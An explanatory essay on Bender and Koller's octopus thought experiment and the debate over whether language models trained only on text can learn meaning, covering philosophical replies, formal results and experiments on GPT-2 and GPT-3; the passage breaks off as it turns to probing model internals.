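# Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment about language models and meaning

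## The octopus story and the argument it illustrates

The octopus test is a thought experiment about what a machine can learn from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined a very clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable and learns to imitate the English passing along it, but never sees anything the messages are about. Bender, of the University of Washington, and Koller, of Saarland University, are computational linguists, and they aimed the story at the language models of the time. The paper grew out of a 2018 Twitter argument and won the theme-paper prize at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, according to Julian Michael (2020) in *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long post on the debate that followed.

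Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings. People now also use the term for chat and agent systems that have had much more training of other kinds, so here "text-only model" means a model trained on text alone, without images, human ratings or results of actions. In 2020 the best-known examples were Google's BERT, which learns by filling in words blanked out of a passage, and OpenAI's GPT-2, which continues a passage. Both did well on tests that seemed to require comprehension, and people described them as if they understood language. BERT's developers wrote of training "a model that understands sentence relationships", and Google praised BERT on its blog for its ability to understand the intent behind a search.

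Bender and Koller argued that claims that language models "understand" or "comprehend" text are gross overclaims if those words carry their ordinary sense, and that the words should be defined if they are technical terms. Some experimental evidence already supported them. On one test of argument comprehension, BERT's score fell to chance once researchers added examples that negated part of the original, which suggests that it had been relying on verbal cues. But a better model might pass any given test, so they wanted an objection that held in principle.

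### The story

Two English speakers, A and B, are each alone on an uninhabited island. Earlier visitors left behind telegraphs connected by an underwater cable, and A and B use them to type messages to each other. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who cannot visit or observe either island, lives on the sea floor and taps the cable. He knows no English at first, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time he predicts with great accuracy how B will respond to whatever A sends. He also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts, and perhaps treats them as roughly interchangeable. But he could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, because the cable carries only messages and he has never seen a coconut.

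Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Whether A notices depends on what she wants to talk about. O has little trouble with small talk. In slides from Bender and Koller's talk, reprinted in the University of Washington course lecture *Neural language models*, A admires a sunset and O replies that it reminds him of lava lamps. Such talk is mostly social and only has to be coherent, so O can probably produce new sentences like the ones B used to send.

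Next A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed building instructions and asks how building it went and how to improve it. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he could not build the catapult even if he had a way to build things underwater. But earlier messages about mangos and nails looked much like this one, and B often answered those with "Cool idea, great job!" O sends the same reply, and A may well be satisfied.

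Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon from them, but O has nothing to offer. Bender and Koller remark that O would fail the test at this point if the bear had not eaten A before she could notice.

*You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a profile of Bender for *New York* magazine, merges the last two episodes, so that a catapult becomes the advice O fails to give about the bear. In the original, O's reply about the catapult satisfies A, though Bender and Koller hold that O still understands nothing. The profile's title alludes to the "stochastic parrot", Bender's later and more famous metaphor.

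### Form, intent and understanding

To say what O lacks, Bender and Koller need definitions. Form is any observable realisation of language: marks on a page, bytes, movements of the tongue or the hands. People produce forms in order to achieve something, such as informing someone, asking for something or just being sociable, and what they want to achieve is the communicative intent. It concerns something outside language, whether the room the speakers are sitting in or an abstract world such as a computer's file system. Meaning is a relation between the two:

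M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) such that speakers can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding means recovering i from e. The University of Washington slides add "in a context", which matters because M pairs most expressions with many intents.

Take "Open the window!" In a kitchen full of smoke, it goes with the wish that the listener unlatch the window over the sink. From a technician on the telephone, it may go with the wish that the listener click on something. The string of letters is the same. So is the conventional meaning, which is roughly that the speaker directs the hearer to make some window open. A second relation covers this constant part:

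C ⊆ E × S

C pairs each expression with the conventional (or "standing") meaning s that English gives it in every context of use. Bender and Koller don't specify what s is, except that it must have an interpretation, such as a way of testing it for truth against a model of the world. For an order, the interpretation would presumably distinguish a world in which the hearer has complied from one in which she has not. So C, like M, connects expressions to something outside language.

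Communication uses both relations. The speaker has an intent and chooses an expression whose conventional meaning fits that intent in the circumstances. The listener hears "Open the window!", reconstructs the conventional meaning, infers the speaker's intent from the smoking pan in the kitchen, and reaches for the latch. Inferring the intent can take more work. In an example Bender and Koller take from Herbert Clark's work on language use, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to work out that this means putting a hand inside the coat flap.

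The definitions also explain why "Cool idea, great job!" satisfied A. She knows English, so she supplies the conventional meaning of the words herself. Believing that B sent them, she uses what she knows of B to infer an intent: B has read the instructions and admires them. There is an intent for her guess to match only if B did send the message. If O sent it, A has supplied all the meaning herself. People do the same with machines they know to be machines. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, formed attachments to it. A judge's impression of a conversation is therefore poor evidence of understanding, since any judge who can read the transcript already knows the relation C and applies it. Michael warns, however, that a sceptic who explains away every good performance like this is no longer responding to evidence.

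### The learning claim and the performance claim

With the definitions in place, the argument is short.

1. Meaning, whether M or C, links expressions to something that is not language.
2. The training data of a text-only model contains expressions and nothing from the other side of the link.
3. A learner that sees one side of a relation, and has no way to form and test guesses about the other side, cannot learn the relation.
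4. So a text-only model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller argue that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to ..." (the learning claim). A second conclusion follows from this claim and one more premise.

5. People talk about their physical, social and mental world, so anyone who is to go on producing meaningful responses must connect words with information about that world.
6. So a text-only model will eventually fail a sensitive enough test, even one that consists only of typed messages.

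This is the performance claim, and the bear example makes it vivid. Someone could accept the learning claim but reject this one, by supposing that an octopus with enough statistics might answer A forever without meaning anything. If a model passes many text-based tests, that is evidence against the performance claim, but it is evidence against the learning claim only for someone who also holds premise 5.

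Bender and Koller encounter this themselves when they discuss machine translation. Researchers were then building translation systems from models that had seen plenty of text in each of two languages but no translated pairs. If those systems ever matched the ones that learn from translated pairs, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. The same reply could be made about any task, which makes the learning claim very hard to refute by performance alone.

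The performance claim is also hard to settle, but for a different reason. As Michael points out, the claim is only that there is some test the learner would fail, or that the learner will eventually be exposed, and no finite run of successes can refute that. Bender and Koller also gave the claim different weight. In the conference chat that Michael quotes, Koller held that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" the learner that has seen only form. Bender wrote that the point was not really whether O could fool A, and that the story was meant to show what is missing from O's input.

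The argument depends most on premise 3, which is supported partly by research on children. English-learning infants pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learn a new label from someone who is attending to the same object as they are, but not from a speaker hidden behind a screen. These findings answer the objection that children acquire language just by listening, but they do not show that a hyper-intelligent octopus with unlimited time would need what a toddler needs.

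Learners do sometimes infer what they never observe. Michael mentions hidden Markov models, which explain a visible sequence by a series of hidden states. A learner that assumes such a model can sometimes recover the states from the visible sequence alone, and then lacks only the key matching each recovered state to a real one. Defenders of premise 3 can answer that this key is what they mean by meaning, but then it matters how big the key has to be. Bender granted in the chat that language is full of structure, and that a learner with "a toe hold somewhere" could in principle get "a long ways".

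Michael applies this to colour words. Suppose O has worked out from the cable where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and washed out to saturated, without knowing what any of those terms mean. He then climbs ashore, and A shows him some light, warm and saturated things, and their opposites. After that, he can use "lavender" correctly. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land." If that is right, the learning claim can be strictly true, but we can infer little from it about how far a text-only model is from meaning.

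### Java, photographs and GPT-2

The octopus must both learn what words mean and reason well enough to help someone facing a bear. To isolate the first task, Bender and Koller give two stricter cases. The first uses the programming language Java, where context matters little and a program's meaning is simply the function from its inputs to its outputs. A language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It gets only the code, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run a program and report the result. In the second case, the model gets large collections of English text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It is then shown a picture and asked how many of the dogs are jumping.

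Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and, given the training, patently unfair. They chose the tests for that reason. Each test is unfair because the training data lacks the link between the expressions and what they are about.

The Java example makes the point less clearly than the photographs do, because programmers write unit tests, lines of code that state what a function ought to return for a given input, and GitHub is full of them. Bender and Koller admit that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to identify and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding (grounding being a link between words and things outside language). Michael doubts that the developer has to do anything. Suppose the text breaks off after `assertEquals(f(x), `. The next item is nearly always the value of f for the input x, so a model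 that predicts the next item already has the task of evaluating f. Michael seems to be right. He allows that programmers choose their tests in biased ways, which could mislead a learner, but the text still contains the results of running programs without anyone having to point them out.

English text also contains something like unit tests, because people write down sums together with their answers. This is relevant to one of the two trials that Bender and Koller ran on GPT-2. They gave it the words "Three plus five equals" and took five completions. Four gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other began a story about someone called Ruby. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and said they would argue that it was beyond "any pure LM". The broader claim did not hold up, since GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, got arithmetic prompts right when the blogger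 Gwern Branwen tried them.

The other trial put GPT-2 in O's place. Asked for help against a bear by someone with only sticks, it returned "You're not going to get away with this!" The authors then wrote a more careful prompt, in which a man named Robinson cries for help and a survivalist begins to answer, and printed the first five completions without selection:

- Punch the bear with one stick, run to the store, and give the bear all the sticks afterwards.
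- Go back to civilisation, take your gun, and try to kill the bear.
- Place the sticks over your head, whereupon your heart will stop and you will feel no fear.
- "#YouCanDoIt", followed by a news item about wildlife officers who remove a grizzly.
- Strap the sticks to your chest and run away.

When Crocodile Dundee replaced the survivalist, GPT-2's advice was to hug the bear and die. Bender and Koller infer that GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks, but could not help because it had not learned what the sentences meant.

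That is one explanation of the failure, but the trial does not rule out others. O trained on B's replies and then had to produce more of them, whereas GPT-2 trained on web pages, where a passage that begins with Robinson and a survivalist is most likely fiction. As Michael argues, a model could have every capacity that good advice requires and still continue the story, because its training rewarded doing so. The incoherent completions do suggest a weak model, but they don't show whether it was weak because it learned only from text, or whether more text would have fixed the problem.

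### What the authors allow

Bender and Koller exempt models trained on data that goes beyond form from their argument. Such data includes text paired with photographs, records of dialogues that show whether the listener understood, and reading-comprehension datasets. It also includes sentence pairs in which an annotator has marked that one sentence follows from the other, because the label states a relation of meaning. They say a model trained on such data might learn some aspects of meaning. GPT-2's developers appended the tag "tl;dr" to a passage to get a summary, and Bender and Koller think that even declaring that the tag stands for summarising may supply more than form. They also say that BERT has "probably learned something about meaning", in the sense that syntax captures something about meaning. By the same reasoning, a chat system trained on human ratings is no longer a language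 model as they define the term, so the argument as written does not apply to it.

Bender and Koller give two answers to the objection that there is surely enough text by now. The first is that the amount is irrelevant in principle, since O may listen for as long as he likes. This only restates premise 3. The second is that O could not even keep up appearances without learning meaning, because people constantly form new intents about a changing world and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This answer is weaker than it looks, because only a learner that cannot generalise has to rely on memorising, and the story has already let O compose new sentences and treat coconuts like mangos. How far a learner can generalise from text has to be tested by experiment.

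### The Chinese room and the symbol grounding problem

The octopus thought experiment has two well-known precursors. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions, and he follows the rules to pass back answers that are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers. He still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program doesn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

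Searle thus grants perfect behaviour at the outset and denies that it shows understanding, whereas Bender and Koller deny that form alone would ever produce such behaviour. Searle's argument also concerns a running program, whose rules may have been written by people who knew Chinese very well. Bender and Koller are concerned with learning, because O has to work out his own rules from what comes down the cable, without help from anyone who knows English. A text-only model that conversed flawlessly for ever would not affect Searle's argument, but it would be strong evidence against the performance claim.

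The two arguments also differ on whether sensors would help. Some of Searle's critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and working limbs. Searle answered that he could sit inside the robot too. Some of the incoming symbols would then come from the camera and some of the outgoing ones would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this and would still be manipulating symbols by their shape. On his view, then, adding photographs to a model's training data would not help it understand. Bender and Koller think it might supply what was missing, to the extent that the data represents what speakers intend.

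On this they are closer to the psychologist Harnad (1990), who asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. He added in a footnote that the entire body of Chinese literature would be no more use. His solution was to connect a basic set of words to the senses through learned detectors that pick out, say, horses and stripes. Other words can then be grounded through description. Someone who has seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognise one from the description "horse" & "stripes". This is much the same idea as Bender's toe hold.

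Harnad blamed lack of grounding for the errors of the programs of his day, such as one that did not "know" that a telephone stays where it is after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Yet he also wrote that grounding is a problem only for those who want to model minds. If ungrounded symbols produced all the intelligent performance that engineers wanted, there would be no reason to ask for more. He thought the decisive test was the "Total Turing Test", which requires a candidate to deal with objects as well as words. Bender and Koller made the riskier claim that a lack of grounding will show in the words alone.

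## Four replies about how words get their meaning

The learning claim could be true even if O were never detected, and specialists are divided over it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the natural language processing researchers in a 2022 survey said text alone could give a model some real understanding of language. Much of the disagreement is about what connects words to the world, for humans as well as for the octopus.

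### Meaning as conceptual role

The argument starts from the premise that meaning links expressions to something that is not language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume this without showing it. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there is no such thing. Even a postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or consist of pheromones if intelligent ants ran the post. Nobody has thought through all these cases in advance, but we accept them as stamps because they play the right role: someone pays for the thing and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. If this view, which philosophers call the conceptual role theory of meaning, is right, much of what a word means lies in how its concept relates to other concepts.

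Those relations leave traces in text, because people use their concepts when they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare text to a low-dimensional projection of thought, like a shadow. Mathematicians have shown that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system moving in several dimensions from a record of only one of them. This suggests that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover, though it doesn't prove that text is enough. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell what a system means by its words from its training data, and that one would have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. This conclusion directly challenges the "a priori" in the learning claim.

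Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that one such relation, entailment, can be recovered from text. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible situation where x is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" (x) entails "John has at least one cat" (y). If speakers pick at random among the sentences they believe, someone who has just said x is exactly as likely to say y next as to repeat x, since anyone who believes x also believes y. But someone who has just said y is less likely to say x next than to repeat y, because some people who say y think John has exactly one cat. A learner who knew the exact frequencies could therefore work out which sentence entails the other without knowing what a cat is.

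Real speakers avoid repeating themselves, so there is a second version of the theorem for speakers who weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the cost of saying it. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

Here p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y, and p(x, end) is the probability that it consists of x alone. Each side compares the probability of adding y with the probability of stopping. The sides are equal when y is as redundant after x as it is after y itself.

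The theorem assumes a model that has learned these probabilities perfectly. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a learner relying on raw counts would need about 10^10 sentences to test entailment between four-word sentences, which is roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10^17 for ten-word sentences. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) also makes clear that the theorem's result amounts to learning semantics from text prediction only if judging entailment is all there is to semantics. Bender and Koller would deny that semantics is limited to entailment.

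Bender and Koller also have a good answer to the accordion example. They define meaning through communicative intents, which can concern abstract or imaginary things, so they don't need an object for every word. Conceptual roles, meanwhile, face the same problem as Harnad's dictionary. Piantadosi and Hill use the equation f = m·a as an example of terms that get their meaning from one another. But Ohm's law, V = I·R, has the same form, so someone who knew only the pattern couldn't tell whether it described forces or voltages. More text would distinguish the two, because people write that forces push things and voltages give shocks, but then "push" and "shock" would need meanings too.

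Piantadosi and Hill accept that O is missing part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. They compare him with people who lived before chemistry, who couldn't have identified water as H2O but certainly meant something by "water". The comparison is too generous to O, because those people could recognize water by sight and he has no way to pick out a coconut. Still, if meaning has many parts and some of them are relations between concepts, then O can learn some meaning from the cable, and the learning claim is too strong as stated. Their reply doesn't refute the narrower claim that he can't learn the part that would let him find a coconut.

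### Reference through a community's history

Externalists, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this view to language models using a story about a picnic. Some ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Meanwhile Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. He has just seen Peano's name for the first time, in an article containing only this mistaken claim.

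The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, because Gödel, not Peano, proved the theorem. Luke's statement is false only if his word "Peano" refers to Peano, yet the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. So something other than Luke's beliefs must connect the word to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen say the word's history connects them, going from Luke to the article and back through earlier speakers to Peano.

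Putnam makes the same point about "water" with his Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", yet they refer to different liquids. The libraries on the two planets could even hold the same books, letter for letter. So Bender and Koller are right that form does not determine reference, but this is also true for human readers.

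A model trained on Luke's article gets the same string with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that if that history is enough for Luke, it may be enough for the model, provided the model counts as part of the community that uses the word. It also doesn't matter that O can't tell a coconut from a mango. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, and when one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", we take her to have said something false about beeches.

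Mandelkern and Linzen note that they ask only whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can *learn* the relation between form and meaning. Both sides could be right, because O's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even if he has learned nothing about them and can't work out what A wants when she uses it. The externalist reply therefore refutes the idea that a model's words must refer to nothing because the model has never encountered what they are about, but it does not refute Bender and Koller's claim about learning.

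Even that depends on what else reference requires, and it may require that the speaker intend to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version of this requirement, on which Luke's word would refer to whoever fits his beliefs, because that would be Gödel, the wrong person. They take more seriously a weaker version, on which the speaker must intend, at least implicitly, to use the word as the community does. Luke has this intention and ants don't. They leave open whether language models have it, but warn against requiring more of a model than we require of a child.

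*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that externalism shows a speaker can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature, but it doesn't follow that a system can refer without intending to. This seems right, and it weakens Mandelkern and Linzen's closing thought experiment. They imagine Izzy, who has been isolated since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and who learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that Izzy's words refer. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so it is easy to attribute intentions to him, while it is doubtful that a language model has any. Oddly, O also has a stronger case for intending to refer than the models he stands for. He is lonely and wants A to keep talking, so he may well intend to use her words as she does.

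Another difficulty is that histories of use don't distinguish good models from bad ones. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that inherited history explains how a model's words may be connected to earlier human uses, but finds this account incomplete. GPT-2 inherited the word "bear" from the same community as every later model. If the word refers to bears in all of them, we can't tell from its reference which of them could help A.

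### Matching the structure of the world

Suppose a traveller has a table of the distances between a dozen towns and a map that shows the towns as unlabelled dots. If the distances are irregular enough, only one way of assigning the names to the dots will fit the table, and she can find it by trial and error. A learner might connect words to things in the same way. If the relations among colour words mirror the relations among colours, and the pattern is irregular enough, only one matching of words to colours will fit.

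As precedent, Piantadosi and Hill mention work that translated between languages by aligning the word representations of text-trained models, with no prior knowledge of which words corresponded. If text and images can be aligned in the same way, that answers Bender and Koller's unlabelled-photograph test, which they called patently unfair. A learner who has both sides of a relation but not the pairing is much better off than one who has only one side, and may be able to work out the pairing.

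This reply works only if the pattern is not too regular. If there were only four towns, at the corners of a square, eight different labellings would fit the table equally well. The traveller also needs the map. O has only the table while he stays on the sea floor, so Bender and Koller can say that he has nothing to match his words against. The reply shows that nobody has to point at a coconut and say "coconut" for O to learn the word, but it does not show that he could learn it without any access to coconuts.

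Some critics go further and suggest that a matching structure inside the model is already a representation of the world, with or without a map. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match is not enough, because such matches are easy to find. The distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but nobody would say that the frog represents asteroids. On the account he adopts, a structure represents something only if the system exploits the match, which means that its processing is sensitive to the structure and the match helps to explain why it succeeds at its task. Place cells in a rat's brain are the standard example. Their connections mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings, and the rat plausibly uses them to plan a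 route.

A rival explanation is always available for a text-only model: its internal states may match the colours only because they match the pattern in which people use colour words, which itself matches the colours. Williams proposes to separate the two explanations by intervening on the model. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney". An experimenter could nudge the model's internal states towards the true pairs of countries and capitals, or towards the pairs that occur together most often, and see which improves its performance more.

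This requires deciding what counts as good performance, which Williams thinks depends on how the model was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because people would go on writing that. A model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and honesty would fail if it gave the same answer. There is therefore an extra reason for it to track the world, but Bender and Koller exempt models of this kind. Williams concludes that a model trained only on text could in principle represent the world, since an internal model of real countries and capitals might be a good way to predict what people write about them. Experiments are needed to find out whether any given model works like this, although the learning claim was supposed to settle the question without them.

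### Text plus a little grounding

Michael's octopus learns colour words from text at sea and then comes ashore, which raises the question of how much it still has to learn. *To Dissect an Octopus* suggests counting the bits needed to describe what the octopus worked out from text, and the bits needed to describe how that matches real things. Here is a rough example with invented numbers.

1. While underwater, O places a hundred colour words on three ten-point scales. Lavender gets 8 for lightness, 3 for warmth and 3 for saturation. Each word takes about ten bits, so he has worked out about a thousand bits in all.
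2. He doesn't know which visible difference each scale stands for, which leaves six possibilities, or which end of each scale is which, which leaves eight. Together that makes 48 possible keys, and choosing among them takes fewer than six bits.
3. Ashore, A shows him something light and something dark, something warm and something cool, something saturated and something washed out. He now has the key.
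4. A lays out some cloths and asks for the lavender one. He looks for a colour that is light, rather cool and washed out, and picks it up, although nobody has ever shown him lavender.

(If three scales are too few to tell lavender from every other pale colour, Michael allows as many as it takes.)

Bender and Koller can say that O learned the word on land, because he could not have picked out a single colour before A's demonstration and could pick out all of them afterwards. Bender has called it a "category error" to credit a system that has seen only form with understanding. On that view, a thousand bits about form don't add up to any meaning, just as knowing everything about a safe except the combination doesn't let you open it.

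Michael's best argument against this is that a perfect reasoner should reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. Suppose O first hears of lavender after he has come ashore and learned the scales, and hears of it only in conversation. He would work out what the word means from what people say about it, as readers often do with new words and as Harnad's learner does with zebras. If he can learn something about lavender from that conversation after learning the scales, it is hard to see why he would have learned nothing from it before.

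Six bits are enough, however, only if O's eyes already sort colours by lightness, warmth and saturation. Real octopuses are probably colour-blind, and a colour-blind octopus could listen for ever, watch A's whole demonstration and still fail to find the lavender cloth. So the key is small only for a learner that already has the right equipment. Michael accepts something like this when he writes that the missing grounding might be a very general built-in assumption, "in the octopus's DNA, so to speak". But every learner has some built-in assumptions, so if these count as grounding, no learner is trained on form alone.

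Java code might already contain some evidence of what it means, in unit-test lines such as `assertEquals(f(x), 8)`. Michael also points to subtler clues. For example, programmers almost always look up items in a list by numbers that fall within its length, which is indirect evidence of what the program's arithmetic produces. Whether such clues are ever enough is a mathematical question, which *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) partly answers.

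They make the learner's position as favourable as they can. The learner can query an oracle about whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the oracle is always correct. The learner can be any computer program and can run for any length of time, but it must finish, so it can make only finitely many queries about an expression. It must then assign the expression a representation. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, compares any two representations and must correctly determine, for every context, whether the expressions have the same value there.

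The learner can succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a condition that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. Simple arithmetic satisfies it. Given "2+2", the learner runs through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle about each, and stops at the first one with the same value, which is "4". Given "3+1", it stops at "4" again. The two expressions get the same representation, so the second program correctly calls them equal. The learner can group sums by value in this way without any information connecting "4" to things in the world, such as the number of legs on a dog.

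Without strong transparency, the learner can fail. One example is a family of languages made up of small programs that use a function `leq()`, which returns True if a number n is less than a number M. Each program sets its own n. M is fixed for the whole language, but the learner doesn't know it, and it may be infinite. Suppose the learner asks whether `leq()` equals True when n is 1, 10 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the answer is no from 1,001 onwards. However many questions the learner asks, an M just above the largest n it tried would give the same answers as an infinite M, so no method works for every language in the family.

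Merrill and colleagues think this result strengthens Bender and Koller's case, and they sketch an English version in which the pronoun "it" stands for the unknown number. They say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. The entailment theorem does not contradict this result, because it assumes that each sentence is true in one fixed set of situations and that exact probabilities are available, whereas the learner here has only finitely many answers.

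But the failure probably has little to do with grounding. A human programmer who could run these programs, but not look up M, would be stuck in the same way, since every run gives her one more yes. Merrill and colleagues themselves note that the result would hold even if the oracle revealed speakers' communicative intents, which Bender and Koller say are missing from text. The failure also depends on demanding perfection over infinitely many cases. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find out all it needs in about twenty questions by repeatedly halving the range. The theorem shows that no finite amount of evidence rules out every alternative, which is also true in science.

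Scientists choose between theories by preferring simple ones, and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, suggests that O could do the same. Early astronomers didn't know why the lights in the sky moved and couldn't influence them, and they tried many wrong theories before finding a better one. O could likewise consider every possible theory of the world above the sea and settle on the simplest one that explains the messages. O's preference for simplicity would then be a built-in assumption of the very general kind that Michael describes.

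Suppose A and B often mention when the tide is high. O could memorise thousands of these remarks, but it is much simpler to suppose that something up there rises and falls about twice a day, a little later each day. O can test this guess about the world against tomorrow's messages. The argument for the learning claim depends on the assumption that a learner who sees only expressions cannot make and test such guesses. If Guerzhoy is right, prediction makes this possible. He adds that Bender and Koller made their mistaken forecast about arithmetic because they overlooked this possibility.

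In this case O also has some help, because he can feel the tides himself. In his questions for students, Guerzhoy calls this "cheating" and asks whether π could play the same role. It might, because the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is the same on the sea floor as on an island. A conversation about geometry could therefore help O start working out what the words mean.

The astronomers had an advantage over O because they could see the planets, while O sees only the messages that A and B choose to send. The simplest theory of a short run of messages may well describe only A's and B's habits of speech, not the islands. A model of the world becomes the simpler theory only when there are enough messages for it to explain. Even then, O could not detect some differences from the messages. If the islands and everyone on them were replaced by their mirror images, A and B would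 go on sending the same messages, so O could never learn from them which of A's hands she calls her left, though she could show him by holding it up.

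## What text-trained models have been found to learn

Only experiments can show whether a real model learns some representation of what people were writing about, and not just their habits of language. Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 and concluded from its failure to add three and five that such sums are beyond "any pure LM" (language model).

### Sums and bears

GPT-3 was a text-only model like GPT-2 but 116 times larger. OpenAI's researchers showed it a few solved addition problems and then tested it on 2,000 random ones of each length. It got every two-digit problem right, 80.2% of three-digit problems, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. The researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit problems in its training text, so the model was not just repeating answers. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a one, as people's do.

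The way numbers were punctuated caused some of the other errors. GPT-3 processes text in chunks of varying length, so 70710 may be one chunk or several, while 70,710 splits in a regular way. Gwern Branwen's page *GPT 3* reports that commas improved the model's arithmetic several times over. Branwen concludes that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge but not that it lacks it, because another prompt might have worked.

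The forecast was wrong, but that does not refute the claim about learning. A sum and its answer are both expressions, so a model that completes "three plus five equals" correctly may still be unable to count eight coconuts. AI systems have since proved major theorems, including the Unique Games Conjecture about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), but their training went beyond text.

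Branwen also tried the bear prompt on GPT-3. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the model gave reasonable-sounding advice after Branwen repeatedly adjusted the prompt. Michael is not impressed, because the US National Park Service's published advice on bears was almost certainly in the training text, and roughly recalling it is very different from thinking up a use for two sticks. Michael also objects that someone being chased by a bear would not have time to keep adjusting the prompt.

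Michael also argues that the scenarios are illustrations, not tests, so an octopus that copes with the bear has not refuted the learning claim. This is correct, but Bender and Koller treated GPT-2's bad answers as a sign that it lacked meaning. By that reasoning, good answers must be at least weak evidence against their view.

It is hard to get anyone to commit to a test in advance. The Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to in sentences designed so that simple word statistics won't help. At a 2015 symposium that Michael attended, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose the test, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. "Then the WSC is not the test we thought it was," she said. Systems later scored over 90%, and researchers did find flaws that made the test easier than its designers had hoped.

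Other trials came closer to O's task of passing for a person. OpenAI asked people to distinguish 200-word (approximately) news articles written by GPT-3 from ones written by humans. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and 86% of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model. Bender commented to Michael that human abilities surely extend well beyond journalism. Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a persona.

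*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites that experiment as proof that the statistics of text are enough to predict language without grounding. If so, the performance claim is false whether or not the learning claim is true. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 on human ratings, so it isn't a text-only model. Five minutes is also a short time to test a claim about what will happen eventually.

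Other researchers looked for failures and found many. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) describe 157 tests of common sense they ran on the model in 2020, using about 80 distinct examples, most of them at two settings. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses. A companion who was right that often would be little use in an emergency, but 71 successes are hard to explain if the model could only manage small talk. Later systems do far better, but most have had training that takes them outside Bender and Koller's argument.

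### Looking inside the model

Good performance alone can hardly refute the claim that models can't learn meaning from text alone, so some researchers have looked inside models for a representation of what the text describes. Bender, however, does not regard the argument as an empirical hypothesis. A model turns each word or symbol into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to read some fact from those numbers, such as the current position in a board game.

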